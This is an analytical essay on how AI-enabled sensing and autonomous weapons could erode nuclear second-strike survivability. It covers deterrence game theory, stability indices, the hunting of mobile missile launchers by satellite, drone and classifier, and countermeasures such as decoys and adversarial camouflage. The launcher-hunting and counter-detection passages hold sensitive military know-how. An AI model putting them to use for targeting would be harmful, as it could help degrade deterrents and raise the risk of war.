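# How AI and Autonomous Weapons Could Destabilise Nuclear Rivalries, with China and India as the Main Case

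## How a secure second strike keeps nuclear rivals from attacking first

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has ever fired one at another nuclear-armed state. The standard explanation is that each expects devastating retaliation. That expectation depends on missiles on trucks, submarines at sea, bombers on runways, and the radars and radio links that connect them to a leader. If a rival could find and destroy enough of these in one attack, both governments would know that the threat of retaliation was empty.

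Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken deterrence in several ways. Software that learns from data can search satellite images and sonar recordings for hidden missiles. Weapons that pick their own targets might hunt down those missiles or start a skirmish that no government ordered. Leaders may rely on advice from AI when they have only minutes to decide. Analysts disagree about how much any of this weakens deterrence, and the effect probably differs between pairs of rivals.

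China and India are nuclear-armed neighbours, and the Line of Actual Control, which separates the territory each holds in the Himalayas, has no agreed markings on the ground. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) reported that both countries were enlarging their arsenals and adding missile submarines and missiles with several warheads each. Deterrence theory, however, came mostly from Americans worrying about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, and it is easiest to learn in that setting.

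### First strikes, second strikes and stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation with whatever survives. Counterforce means attacks on nuclear weapons, launchers, bases or command systems. It includes conventional attacks, because a drone carrying ordinary explosives can also wreck a missile truck. Survivability is the chance that enough nuclear forces outlast an attack to retaliate. How much is enough depends on how much punishment a particular enemy would accept, and much of the argument depends on that judgement.

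Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. Strategic stability requires both crisis stability and little pressure to build up arms. Two states could have crisis stability without strategic stability, for instance if each kept its missiles safe only by building new ones faster than the other could target them.

Analysts use the word "stability" in different ways. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts first-strike stability at the core of strategic stability. Under first-strike stability, when both sides want to avoid war, neither feels pressure to strike pre-emptively, so any war that does come is deliberate. The RAND analyst Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, complained that people tend to call the weapons they like stabilising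 and the weapons they dislike destabilising, without giving either term a concrete meaning. A simple model, such as the one below, is a good guard against that habit.

### Automated, AI-enabled and autonomous

Writers on military technology often fail to distinguish three properties. An automated system carries out steps that its programmers fixed in advance, such as sounding an alarm when a sensor reading exceeds a set level. An AI-enabled system, in the sense that matters today, uses machine learning to draw patterns from data instead of following a complete set of written rules. To teach it to recognise a missile truck, engineers train it on examples instead of giving it an exact description. It may fail on a truck that differs from those examples in a way the engineers did not anticipate.

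Boulanin and colleagues define autonomy as a machine's ability to execute tasks without human input, through the interaction of computer programming with the environment. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI. A landmine comes close to meeting the definition, with a pressure plate serving as its programming. An AI-enabled program that flags suspicious vehicles for a human analyst, however, is not a weapon. Nuclear systems already include plenty of automation without machine learning. Horowitz gives two Soviet examples: the Oko early-warning system, which produced a false report of an American attack in 1983, and Perimeter, a system for passing on launch authority if the leadership stopped responding.

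People also describe weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine may propose a target but cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. These labels describe formal authority, and actual control can be much weaker. For example, a supervisor on the loop may have almost no influence if they have only four seconds to veto an attack, and an operator in the loop adds little control if they approve every suggestion without checking it.

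### Deterrence rests on what survives

The idea that a nuclear power must guarantee its ability to retaliate is nearly as old as the bomb. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that America's first and most vital step was to make sure it could retaliate in kind. Austin Long quotes him in *Deterrence* (2008), a history of six decades of work at RAND, the think tank where much of this theory developed. By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many people thought this was enough to stop either from attacking.

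In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) criticised the habit of counting weapons before an attack, when what matters is how many remain afterwards. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be insane. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were dispersed to ten separate bases and sheltered as well as engineers knew how, he argued, the chance of any given one surviving an attack on that scale would be around one in a million.

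Buying more unprotected bombers was a poor solution too, because they cost far more than the missiles needed to destroy them. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and an enemy missile costing perhaps sixteen million dollars could destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that malfunction or miss, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at about ten to one against the defender.

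Survival is also just one of six requirements on his list, and a retaliatory force must meet all of them to deter an attack. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack, and someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. The Polaris missile submarine, then in development, seemed very likely to survive but rather poor at receiving orders, because long-distance communications can be jammed and command centres destroyed. An attacker can exploit whichever requirement the force is least able to meet, so a technology that does nothing to the missiles themselves can still weaken a deterrent if it prevents leaders from giving the order to retaliate.

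Wohlstetter thought many of his contemporaries underestimated how many surviving weapons deterrence required. He observed that the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered, so a Soviet planner who expected smaller losses might accept them. This is the weakest part of his case. Soviet leaders did not choose those losses in advance to achieve a policy goal, and Davis, thirty years later, judged that political leaders place enormous value on avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their homeland. But however much loss leaders would tolerate, Wohlstetter's narrower claim holds that a weapon destroyed on the ground contributes nothing to retaliation.

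### The fear of being second

Vulnerability creates a danger even between two governments that both want peace. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. Yet either may shoot in self-defence, because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot.

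Schelling argued that the danger between two gunfighters comes from the advantage of shooting first. If both were sure of living long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would gain by firing early, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would. He concluded, in a view many readers still find perverse, that weapons that can only kill civilians in retaliation are defensive in this sense. They give their owner no reason to attack first, whereas weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos make a first strike tempting.

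In a simple game that formalises this reasoning, two rivals in a crisis each choose whether to wait or attack. The table below shows one player's payoffs, with higher numbers being better, and the same payoffs apply to the other player.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 2 | 0 |
| **Attack** | *t* | 1 |

If both sides wait, the outcome is worth 2 to each. If both attack, it is worth 1 to each. If only one attacks, it is worth 0 to the side that waited and *t* to the attacker, so *t* measures the temptation to strike first.

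Let *p* be a player's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. Waiting then yields 2 with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, or 2(1 − *p*) on average. Attacking yields *t* with probability 1 − *p* and 1 with probability *p*, or *t*(1 − *p*) + *p*. As long as *t* is below 2, attacking is better when

*p* > (2 − *t*) / (3 − *t*).

Attacking an opponent who would have waited lowers a player's payoff by 2 − *t*, while waiting when the opponent attacks lowers it by 1, from 1 to 0. A player should attack when an enemy strike is likely enough that the expected loss from wrongly waiting exceeds the expected loss from wrongly attacking. Schelling gives a more general form of this comparison in a footnote.

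At *t* = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so striking makes sense only if a player thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. The threshold falls to 1/3 at *t* = 1.5, to 1/11 (about nine per cent) at *t* = 1.9, and to below one per cent at *t* = 1.99. Peace remains the best outcome for each player throughout this range, but as *t* rises, a smaller suspicion of attack is enough to make striking worthwhile.

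The threshold reaches zero at *t* = 2. Above 2 it no longer applies, because attacking is better whatever the opponent does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma in which each side attacks and receives 1, though both would have preferred the 2 they would each get from mutual restraint. When *t* is below 2, mutual restraint is self-sustaining if each side trusts the other to wait, but mutual attack is self-sustaining too. When *t* is above 2, trust no longer helps, because a leader would attack even if certain that the rival would wait.

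### Why survivability keeps the temptation low

A small extension makes *t* depend on whether the opponent's weapons survive a first strike. It is modelled on another footnote, in which Schelling multiplies the value of winning by the chance of achieving surprise. Suppose a first strike is worth 3 to the attacker if it completely disarms the opponent and 1 if it does not, the same as an ordinary mutual war. If *d* is the chance of disarming the opponent, then *t* = 1 + 2*d*.

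| Chance that a first strike disarms (*d*) | Value of striking first (*t*) | Fear needed to justify attacking (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 45% | 1.9 | 1/11 |
| 50% | 2 | none |

The value of 3 for a disarming victory is invented, and changing it changes *t*. A leader who valued a disarming victory at 2, the same as continued peace, would not reach *t* = 1.9 until the strike had a 90 per cent chance of working. No one can look up these values for any government. But whatever the exact values, as long as a disarming victory is worth more than a mutual war, anything that lets more retaliatory weapons survive lowers *d*, and therefore *t*.

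The value of a nuclear force depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, not just on how many there are. Schelling remarked that 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a ten per cent chance of surviving. Forces that are safe now may not stay safe. *Stability* (1958), an American paper on how to judge inspection schemes against surprise attack, describes stability as deteriorating as intercontinental missiles improve, unless harder bases, better basing patterns, shelters and active defences compensate.

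A state is also less tempted to strike first when its own force can survive an attack. The game's payoff of 0 for being attacked while waiting assumes a force that suffers badly from going second. If more of the force would survive, and the payoff is therefore 0.5, the threshold at *t* = 1.9 rises from 1/11 to 1/6. The state then risks less by waiting for better information. Rivals therefore share an interest in each other's safety. Schelling compares them to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

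Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a similar threshold, the "critical risk", which is the probability of an enemy strike at which a government is indifferent between waiting and striking. His formula differs slightly because he gave the striker the same payoff whatever the opponent was about to do. With the payoffs used here, the critical risk is 1 − *t*/2, which is again 1/2 at *t* = 1 but only 1/20 at *t* = 1.9.

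Ellsberg used the example of the medium-range missiles the United States was placing in Europe, which stood at fixed, unprotected sites and took a long time to fire. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they added little to American retaliation, but they would add a lot to an American first strike. Ellsberg concluded that the deployment lowered the critical risk on both sides, because the Soviets now had more to lose by going second and the Americans had more to gain by going first. Judged only by whether it increased the damage the Soviets would suffer if they attacked, the deployment looked like a small improvement. A powerful weapon that is easy to destroy is close to the worst thing one can add to a crisis, and the same test applies to any new system, including one that uses AI.

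The threshold also falls when peace gets worse. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on comparative risks, so a government facing disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, or a revolt spreading towards home, might judge a surprise attack less dangerous than restraint. In the game, suppose a losing border war cuts the value of continued restraint from 2 to 1.6. With *t* at 1.5, the fear needed to justify attacking drops from 1/3 to 1/11, so a limited clash can raise the risk of nuclear attack even if neither side moves a missile.

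### Do fears feed on each other?

The burglar story suggests a spiral in which each man's fear increases the other's. Schelling's first attempt to derive that spiral from rational choice failed. In his version of the game, mutual restraint is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, mutual attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each player also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is the same for both, they do better to wait when it is below 0.5 and to attack when it is above. For example, at 0.2 waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, while at 0.8 waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1.

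A fear of attack either leaves both players' decisions unchanged or makes war certain. It does not grow from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4 as they think about it. War becomes certain if even one player's figure crosses the limit, because the opponent attacks in self-defence and the first player, foreseeing this, attacks too. This result assumes that both sides can clearly see the underlying risks, whereas real governments guess at them in secret.

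The spiral returned once Schelling gave the players imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one error generally increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will therefore demand less evidence before it responds, which raises the chance that it starts a war over a false alarm. Its rival, seeing the greater danger, tends to do the same, so war becomes more likely even though both governments are behaving sensibly.

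Schelling found that when two rivals are in the same position and each values a successful surprise attack less than peace, both would be better off with no warning systems at all. If they value a successful surprise attack more than peace, some warning is needed to reduce the temptation to strike, even though it brings false alarms. He added that technical improvements in warning are not always stabilising, because some would lead each side to accept more false alarms than before. An agreement to react less readily to alarms would help, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot see how long a government will wait to be sure.

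### Measuring first-strike stability

Later analysts tried to measure the stability of real arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly each superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked the enemy's first strike. They call a situation stable when, in a crisis, neither superpower sees a motive for the other to strike first. Such calculations rely on exchange models, which simulate a massive attack, count the surviving weapons, and estimate the damage they would do in retaliation.

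A common way to turn the result into an index is to divide the damage a side would suffer if it struck first by the damage it would suffer if it struck second, then multiply the two sides' ratios. If each side would suffer 70 units of damage by striking first and 100 by striking second, each ratio is 0.7 and the index is 0.49. An index near 1 would mean that striking first spares a side almost no damage. Multiplying the ratios reflects reciprocal fear, because each side's incentive to strike first gives the other side reason to worry.

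Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. More surprisingly, they found that merely cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals. A follow-up, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990), concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability. The usual reasoning is that a defence too thin to stop a full attack may still cope with the weaker retaliation of a force already damaged by a first strike.

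Chrzanowski (1991), who had run similar calculations at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, made only modest claims for such indices in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*. The results depend on assumptions about how many forces are on alert, whether missiles leave their silos promptly after an attack, and which targets retaliation must cover. He thought the models could address only a narrow class of stability questions, and that their main lesson, the importance of survivable basing, was self-evident. He also gave a warning that remains relevant. If a retaliatory force comes to depend on a few intelligence and data-processing centres to be effective, those centres become targets worth striking first.

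More seriously, exchange models leave out the person who decides. Davis used short scenarios, history and research on human judgement to look for plausible ways in which a leader might order a first strike. Most of the reasoning paths he identified involved desperation and fatalism. A leader comes to believe that total war is inevitable and imminent, or that the enemy is almost certain to strike first, and feels compelled to act, whereas an exchange model would include only an incentive. People under that strain are likely to dwell on worst cases, and they resist information that contradicts what they already think. An index computed from warheads and silos can indicate stability even while a frightened leader misreads a troop movement. Davis also pointed out that the important measure is the chance of avoiding a first strike over decades, and that small risks add up. A one per cent risk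 in each of twenty separate crises amounts to a total risk of about eighteen per cent.

His alternative also has a weakness, which he acknowledged. There have been no nuclear first strikes between nuclear-armed rivals, so nobody can test a model of how leaders would decide to launch one. The index is best used as a measure of one factor in that decision. It gives some information about *t*, but very little about what a particular leader will believe *p* to be in a crisis.

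### Two routes for AI and autonomous weapons

AI and autonomous weapons could upset this arrangement by raising *t*. Better sensing could locate mobile launchers or missile submarines that were previously safe because they were hidden, and large numbers of autonomous weapons might then attack them, perhaps without using nuclear warheads. Interference with communications would have a similar effect, by stopping a surviving force at Wohlstetter's third hurdle. These capabilities could be destabilising even if they work imperfectly or don't yet exist. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a state may see a rival's investment in AI, even non-nuclear AI, as a future threat to its second strike, and may react long before the rival deploys anything. They add that a weaker state could also use AI to improve its own nuclear forces and restore the balance.

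The other way AI and autonomous weapons could destabilise a nuclear rivalry is by raising each side's estimate of *p*. A warning system might report an attack that is not happening. Drones might exchange fire at a border faster than officers can explain it, and the rival government might take the exchange for the start of a larger attack. A government unsure of its deterrent might automate more of its launch process, which would give its rival another reason for fear. Horowitz thinks governments are less likely to do this when they are confident in their second strike.

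Better sensors for finding launchers make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a false alarm raises a leader's estimate of the chance of an enemy attack from five per cent to twenty. If launchers are well hidden and *t* is 1, the threshold for firing first is fifty per cent, so the leader has time to find out what went wrong. If sensors have pushed *t* to 1.9, the threshold is nine per cent, and the same false alarm gives the leader a reason to fire.

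## Finding mobile missile launchers with AI

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. Unlike a silo, which is built to withstand attack, it survives only while the enemy does not know where it is. According to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020), accurate weapons have made fixed sites so vulnerable that nearly every nuclear state except the United States now prefers mobile missiles. If software could find those trucks, much of the world's retaliatory force would lose its protection.

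*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimates from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31, an intercontinental missile, is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes when loaded, close to the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) reports that the unit firing the shorter-range DF-21 has six vehicles, including separate trucks for power, aiming and fire control, and that Chinese crews can launch only from sites surveyed in advance. The crews keep the missiles underground in peacetime, move them to concealed sites on warning of war, and drive to a launch site when ordered.

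For a long time, attempts to destroy mobile missile launchers mostly failed. Wu notes that the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, with no evidence that any destroyed a launcher.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) started the modern argument that computers have made mobile launchers easier to find. Sensors are now carried on more kinds of platform, detect more kinds of signal, observe for longer, resolve finer detail and send back data almost immediately. Lieber and Press thought that no single trend was decisive, but that the trends together put concealment "under great duress".

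One study modelled a hypothetical American-led hunt for North Korean launchers. It mapped the country's roads and calculated which stretches the mountains would hide from a radar satellite at each point in its orbit. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres could view 90 per cent of the roads on average, and each satellite makes such a pass two or three times a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military and intelligence radar satellites, a launcher crew might have as little as 24 minutes between passes.

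Drones would fill some of the gaps. Four drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country could inspect 84 per cent of the roads if each had five minutes to fly towards a suspicious vehicle. Together the two groups would cover 97 per cent.

These percentages measure how much of the road network a sensor could view, not how many launchers it would find. North Korea is also small and has sea on two sides, and Lieber and Press assume that the stealthy drones survive its air defences. Their estimates are good evidence that a weak state can no longer rely on its roads being out of sight, but they don't show how anyone would distinguish launchers from other traffic.

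### Collecting images and signals

A military hunting for a mobile launcher has to collect images and signals, detect a possible launcher in them, identify it, locate it, track it and pass its position to a weapon. Machine learning helps most with the middle steps.

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which coincide over land about 30 per cent of the time on average, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Using a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once less than one per cent of the time. The company Planet has 21 satellites that together photograph a given place about six times a day, and it plans to increase this to thirty. Even if evenly spaced, thirty photographs a day would be 48 minutes apart,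 and cloud would spoil some of them.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives sharp images of stationary objects. Another mode detects moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite could use this mode to detect cars travelling as slowly as 8 km/h. But a truck that parks no longer shows up there, and whoever is tracking it has to find it again among all the other parked trucks.

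Watching continuously from space used to be unaffordable. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of a 21-satellite radar system. The system would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each can search only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. The cost of searching a given area has therefore fallen far less than the price of a satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still expect that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface.

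At this step, machine learning would help by deciding where to point sensors next and combining the data they return. Bracken argues that no single sensor will deliver a breakthrough, and that the danger to mobile missiles comes from many sensors detecting the same target repeatedly. These sources include drone video, mobile phones, security cameras and hacked computers. AI cannot bring a satellite overhead sooner than its orbit allows, or let it see through a mountain or into a tunnel.

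### Picking launchers out of traffic

Satellites collect far more images than analysts could study, so software has to search them first for possible launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that deep neural networks, the type of machine learning behind modern image recognition, now outperform people on many benchmark tests but still often fail in real use.

Mobile missile launchers are harder to find than many other military objects because each is a single long truck in a country with many other long trucks. An anti-aircraft missile site, by contrast, is usually a large installation with a distinctive layout, and fixed sites stay in one place.

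Because launchers are rare, even an accurate program can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a program examines a million objects, of which 100 are launchers. It recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags one per cent of everything else. It would then flag 99 launchers and 9,999 other objects, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the four stealthy drones from the North Korean example spent five minutes on each flagged object, they would need almost nine days to check them all, and most of the trucks would have moved by then.

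A second look removes most of the false finds if its errors are independent of the first look's. It keeps 98 of the launchers and wrongly passes only one per cent of the false finds, leaving about 100 false finds. But errors often repeat. For example, a lorry carrying a long steel tank may look like a launcher in every picture. The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 of the original false finds are lookalikes of this sort, which pass every time.

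| Looks that must all agree | Launchers still flagged | False finds if errors are independent | False finds with 1,000 persistent lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 1,001 |

Three looks almost solve the problem of false finds if the errors in each image are independent. But if the same objects resemble launchers in every image, about ten false finds remain for every launcher after three looks, and a hundred more images of the same kind would not help.

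A different kind of sensor might distinguish missile trucks from the tankers that look like them. If only one in a hundred of the thousand lookalike tankers also produces the ground vibrations of a loaded missile truck, a roadside sensor would cut the number of lookalikes to ten. Combining sensors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, and two cameras looking down on the same painted canvas will make the same one.

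The hunter can also miss the same real launchers on every look. If 20 of the 100 are in tunnels, every look will miss those 20, and three looks will find about 78 launchers instead of 97. Requiring more sensors to agree also rejects more real launchers. The hunter can loosen that requirement to catch them, but will then mistake more tankers for launchers.

Knowing where to search may help more than having a better classifier. Lieber and Press give a large role to peacetime work that identifies garrisons, patrol routes and routines. If that work narrows the search from a million objects to 10,000 without losing any launchers, the same program produces 99 false finds on the first look. A classifier searching the full million would need a false-positive rate a hundred times lower to match that. Machine learning can help narrow the search by sifting years of images for places that heavy convoys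 visit, and there is plenty of time to do this in peacetime.

### Keeping up with a moving truck

A sensor that scans a wide area usually gives a position too rough to aim at, so the side hunting the launcher sends a more precise sensor to pinpoint it. Satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by triangulation. Software can match the result to a map in seconds, but the position starts to go out of date immediately.

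A truck that can travel at speed *v* for time *t* may be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)². Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the area. For a launcher moving at 40 km/h:

| Age of the position | Greatest distance travelled | Possible area | Possible stretch of a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 km | 13 km² | 4 km |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 20 km |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 804 km² | 32 km |

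Dependence on roads shrinks these areas, because a heavy truck cannot drive across a rice field or up a cliff. On one road with no junctions, the distance to search grows only in proportion to the delay. Each junction adds branches, so a dense road network brings the search area closer to the full circle.

The area a truck could be in depends on the time between the last good look at it and a weapon's arrival. Li used a flight time of 14 minutes for an American submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away. If analysts need an hour to study an image before launch, the total is 74 minutes and the truck may be anywhere in about 7,600 square kilometres. If software does their work in one minute, the total is 15 minutes and the area is 314 square kilometres. Faster analysis cannot produce another gain this large, because nearly all the remaining delay is flight time. Cutting the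 last minute of analysis to nothing would reduce the area only to 274 square kilometres.

To track a mobile launcher, a military must observe it often enough not to lose it. Software can predict a vehicle's likely route and match it to the next sighting, but every gap between sightings creates a chance of following the wrong vehicle, for instance after two trucks enter the same tunnel. With 24-minute gaps, the software must make 60 matches a day. Even if each match has only a one per cent chance of error, the chance of still following the right launcher after a day is about 55 per cent. With 20 launchers to follow, at least one track would almost certainly be wrong.

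A computer network can easily send a launcher's position to a weapon, but a missile already in flight can't easily use it. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and the warheads cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. The United States has avoided equipping its nuclear missiles to receive new target information in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. An attacker would therefore have to barrage everywhere the launcher could have gone. That takes several warheads, perhaps a dozen, if the launcher is confined to one road, and several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. Weapons already waiting near the launcher would shorten the delay, if they could survive there.

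Li calculated that if American commanders knew where all of a force of twenty DF-31 launchers were when war began, they had enough warheads to destroy every one, even with the trucks already moving. But he doubted that the space radar then under discussion could track the launchers persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures.

### Decoys, disguise and jamming

The launcher's owner can interfere with every step of the search. Crews can dash between shelters while no satellite is overhead, although 24-minute gaps leave them little margin. They can use landlines or very short radio bursts to reduce the signals an enemy can intercept. Jammers and radar-absorbing materials spoil radar images, air defences threaten drones, and anti-satellite weapons threaten satellites, though large constellations are harder to disable. The US Army and Marine Corps have begun to face the problem of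 hiding their own mobile launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats the survival of these launchers as an open question and suggests that interfering with Chinese surveillance may prove crucial.

Making the missile truck look ordinary may be better than hiding it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries were on Soviet roads, and Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images would not have shown the difference. Lookalikes such as these would fill the last column of the false-alarm table.

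Decoys have the same effect but cost the owner more. If an attacker cannot distinguish 900 decoys from 100 real launchers, it has 1,000 targets. At a dozen warheads per target, the number of warheads it needs rises from 1,200 to 12,000, which is more than any state owns. Radio decoys are cheaper than physical ones. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce their traffic.

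Small, deliberate changes to an image can also make a neural network misclassify it while a human analyst notices nothing odd. Doing this with paint on a real truck is much harder, because the pattern must work from many angles, in changing light, and against a network that the pattern's designer has probably never seen. It would be simpler for the launcher's owner to save some types of camouflage for wartime. A classifier trained on years of peacetime images would then have to classify images of unfamiliar camouflage when its accuracy mattered most. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a long conventional war might give the side hunting the launchers time to adapt, but the run-up to a nuclear war probably would not.

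Lieber and Press have a good reply to some of this. The owner has to defeat every sensor at once, including ones it does not know about, and many countermeasures create new weaknesses. Crews who stay off the radio are harder to locate but also easier to cut off from their commanders. Launchers kept away from the coast to avoid offshore drones are crowded into a smaller area inland. Extra guards around a tunnel may show an analyst which tunnel to watch. States trying to find launchers also tend to be richer than the states that own them. This reply is persuasive for North Korea facing the United States, but less so for an owner that can shoot down drones and threaten satellites. Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable state could counter persistent tracking, though they are unsure it would feel safe without also building more weapons.

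Specialists disagree about how well tunnels protect missiles. Zhao, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, analysed American conventional strikes on China's shorter-range nuclear forces and concluded that robust underground facilities might protect them effectively. Wu is less confident, because an attacker can aim at the entrances and trap the missiles inside. Collapsing an entrance does not destroy the missiles, so whether it prevents retaliation depends on how quickly the crew can dig out and whether the attacker can keep striking.

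### Wu's model of Chinese survival

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's ability to retaliate after a first strike. He modelled attacks by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation far from assured. China nevertheless kept a small force for decades, so Wu inferred that its leaders set a very low standard for effective deterrence. They seem to have thought it enough that no attacker could be sure of destroying the whole force.

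*Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reruns the model for China's forces in 2025 and for a larger force projected for 2035, using detection probabilities from Wu's study. The model assumes that China disperses its mobile intercontinental missiles to underground forward sites in a crisis, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them. In its results, very few mobile launchers survive an attack in peacetime, when most are in known garrisons. More survive on high alert, but if American surveillance keeps improving, at most 22 launchers survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total.

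The result depends heavily on detection probabilities that only a few intelligence agencies can check. If the true figures are half as high, many more launchers survive. CSIS also says the attack would be hard to carry out. The United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia, its conventional cruise missiles might be depleted and lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and it could not count on the control of the air that loitering aircraft need. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would still devastate American cities.

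The gap between the peacetime and high-alert results is more worrying than either number, because it gives China a reason to disperse its launchers early in a crisis and an attacker a reason to strike before they disperse. Satellites that cannot track a truck through hills may still detect crews preparing to leave a garrison, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could create an apparent opportunity for a pre-emptive attack. Nobody knows how rivals would react to a full dispersal because no country has ever carried one out, according to Bracken. Monitoring activity at a few known garrisons is also much easier for AI than finding 100 trucks among a million objects. The earliest danger from better sensing may therefore come before the launchers leave their garrisons.

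### How good the hunt would have to be

In the game from the previous section, a 45 per cent chance of disarming the opponent raised the value of striking first to 1.9, and believing there was a nine per cent chance of being attacked was then enough to justify striking. For a 45 per cent chance of destroying all 20 of an opponent's launchers, an attacker needs about a 96 per cent chance of destroying each one, if the outcomes are independent. For 100 launchers, it needs 99.2 per cent for each. Even if its weapons never missed, the attacker would need each of the six steps in the chain to succeed about 99.3 per cent of the time to have a 96 per cent chance against one launcher.

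Recent experience falls well short of that. After its June 2025 campaign against Iran, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of the Iranian force. CSIS considers this a better guide to an attack on strategic forces than the Scud hunt, because Israel had far more at stake and had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling in drones. Iran's retaliation shrank from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in later ones. But about two-thirds of the launchers survived, and Iran was firing conventional missiles over several days, which gave Israel many more chances to find them than it would have against a nuclear force that needs to fire only once. The campaign shows that a modern air force with good spies can badly damage a mobile force, which the Scud hunt had given reason to doubt.

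The assumption of independence could also fail in the hunter's favour. An agent who hands over the dispersal plan, or a hacker inside the command network, might expose every launcher at once. The chance of disarming the opponent would then roughly equal the chance that this intelligence was right. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because a force can go from safe to vulnerable almost overnight without its owner knowing.

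An attacker might also accept less than complete success. If it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it should expect two to survive. Most governments would find that appalling, and Wu quotes the former British defence secretary Denis Healey's rule that a five per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians. A leader who trusted missile defences to stop the last few warheads might accept that risk. CSIS notes that advocates of stronger American defences want them to handle attacks about as large as China's surviving force could deliver.

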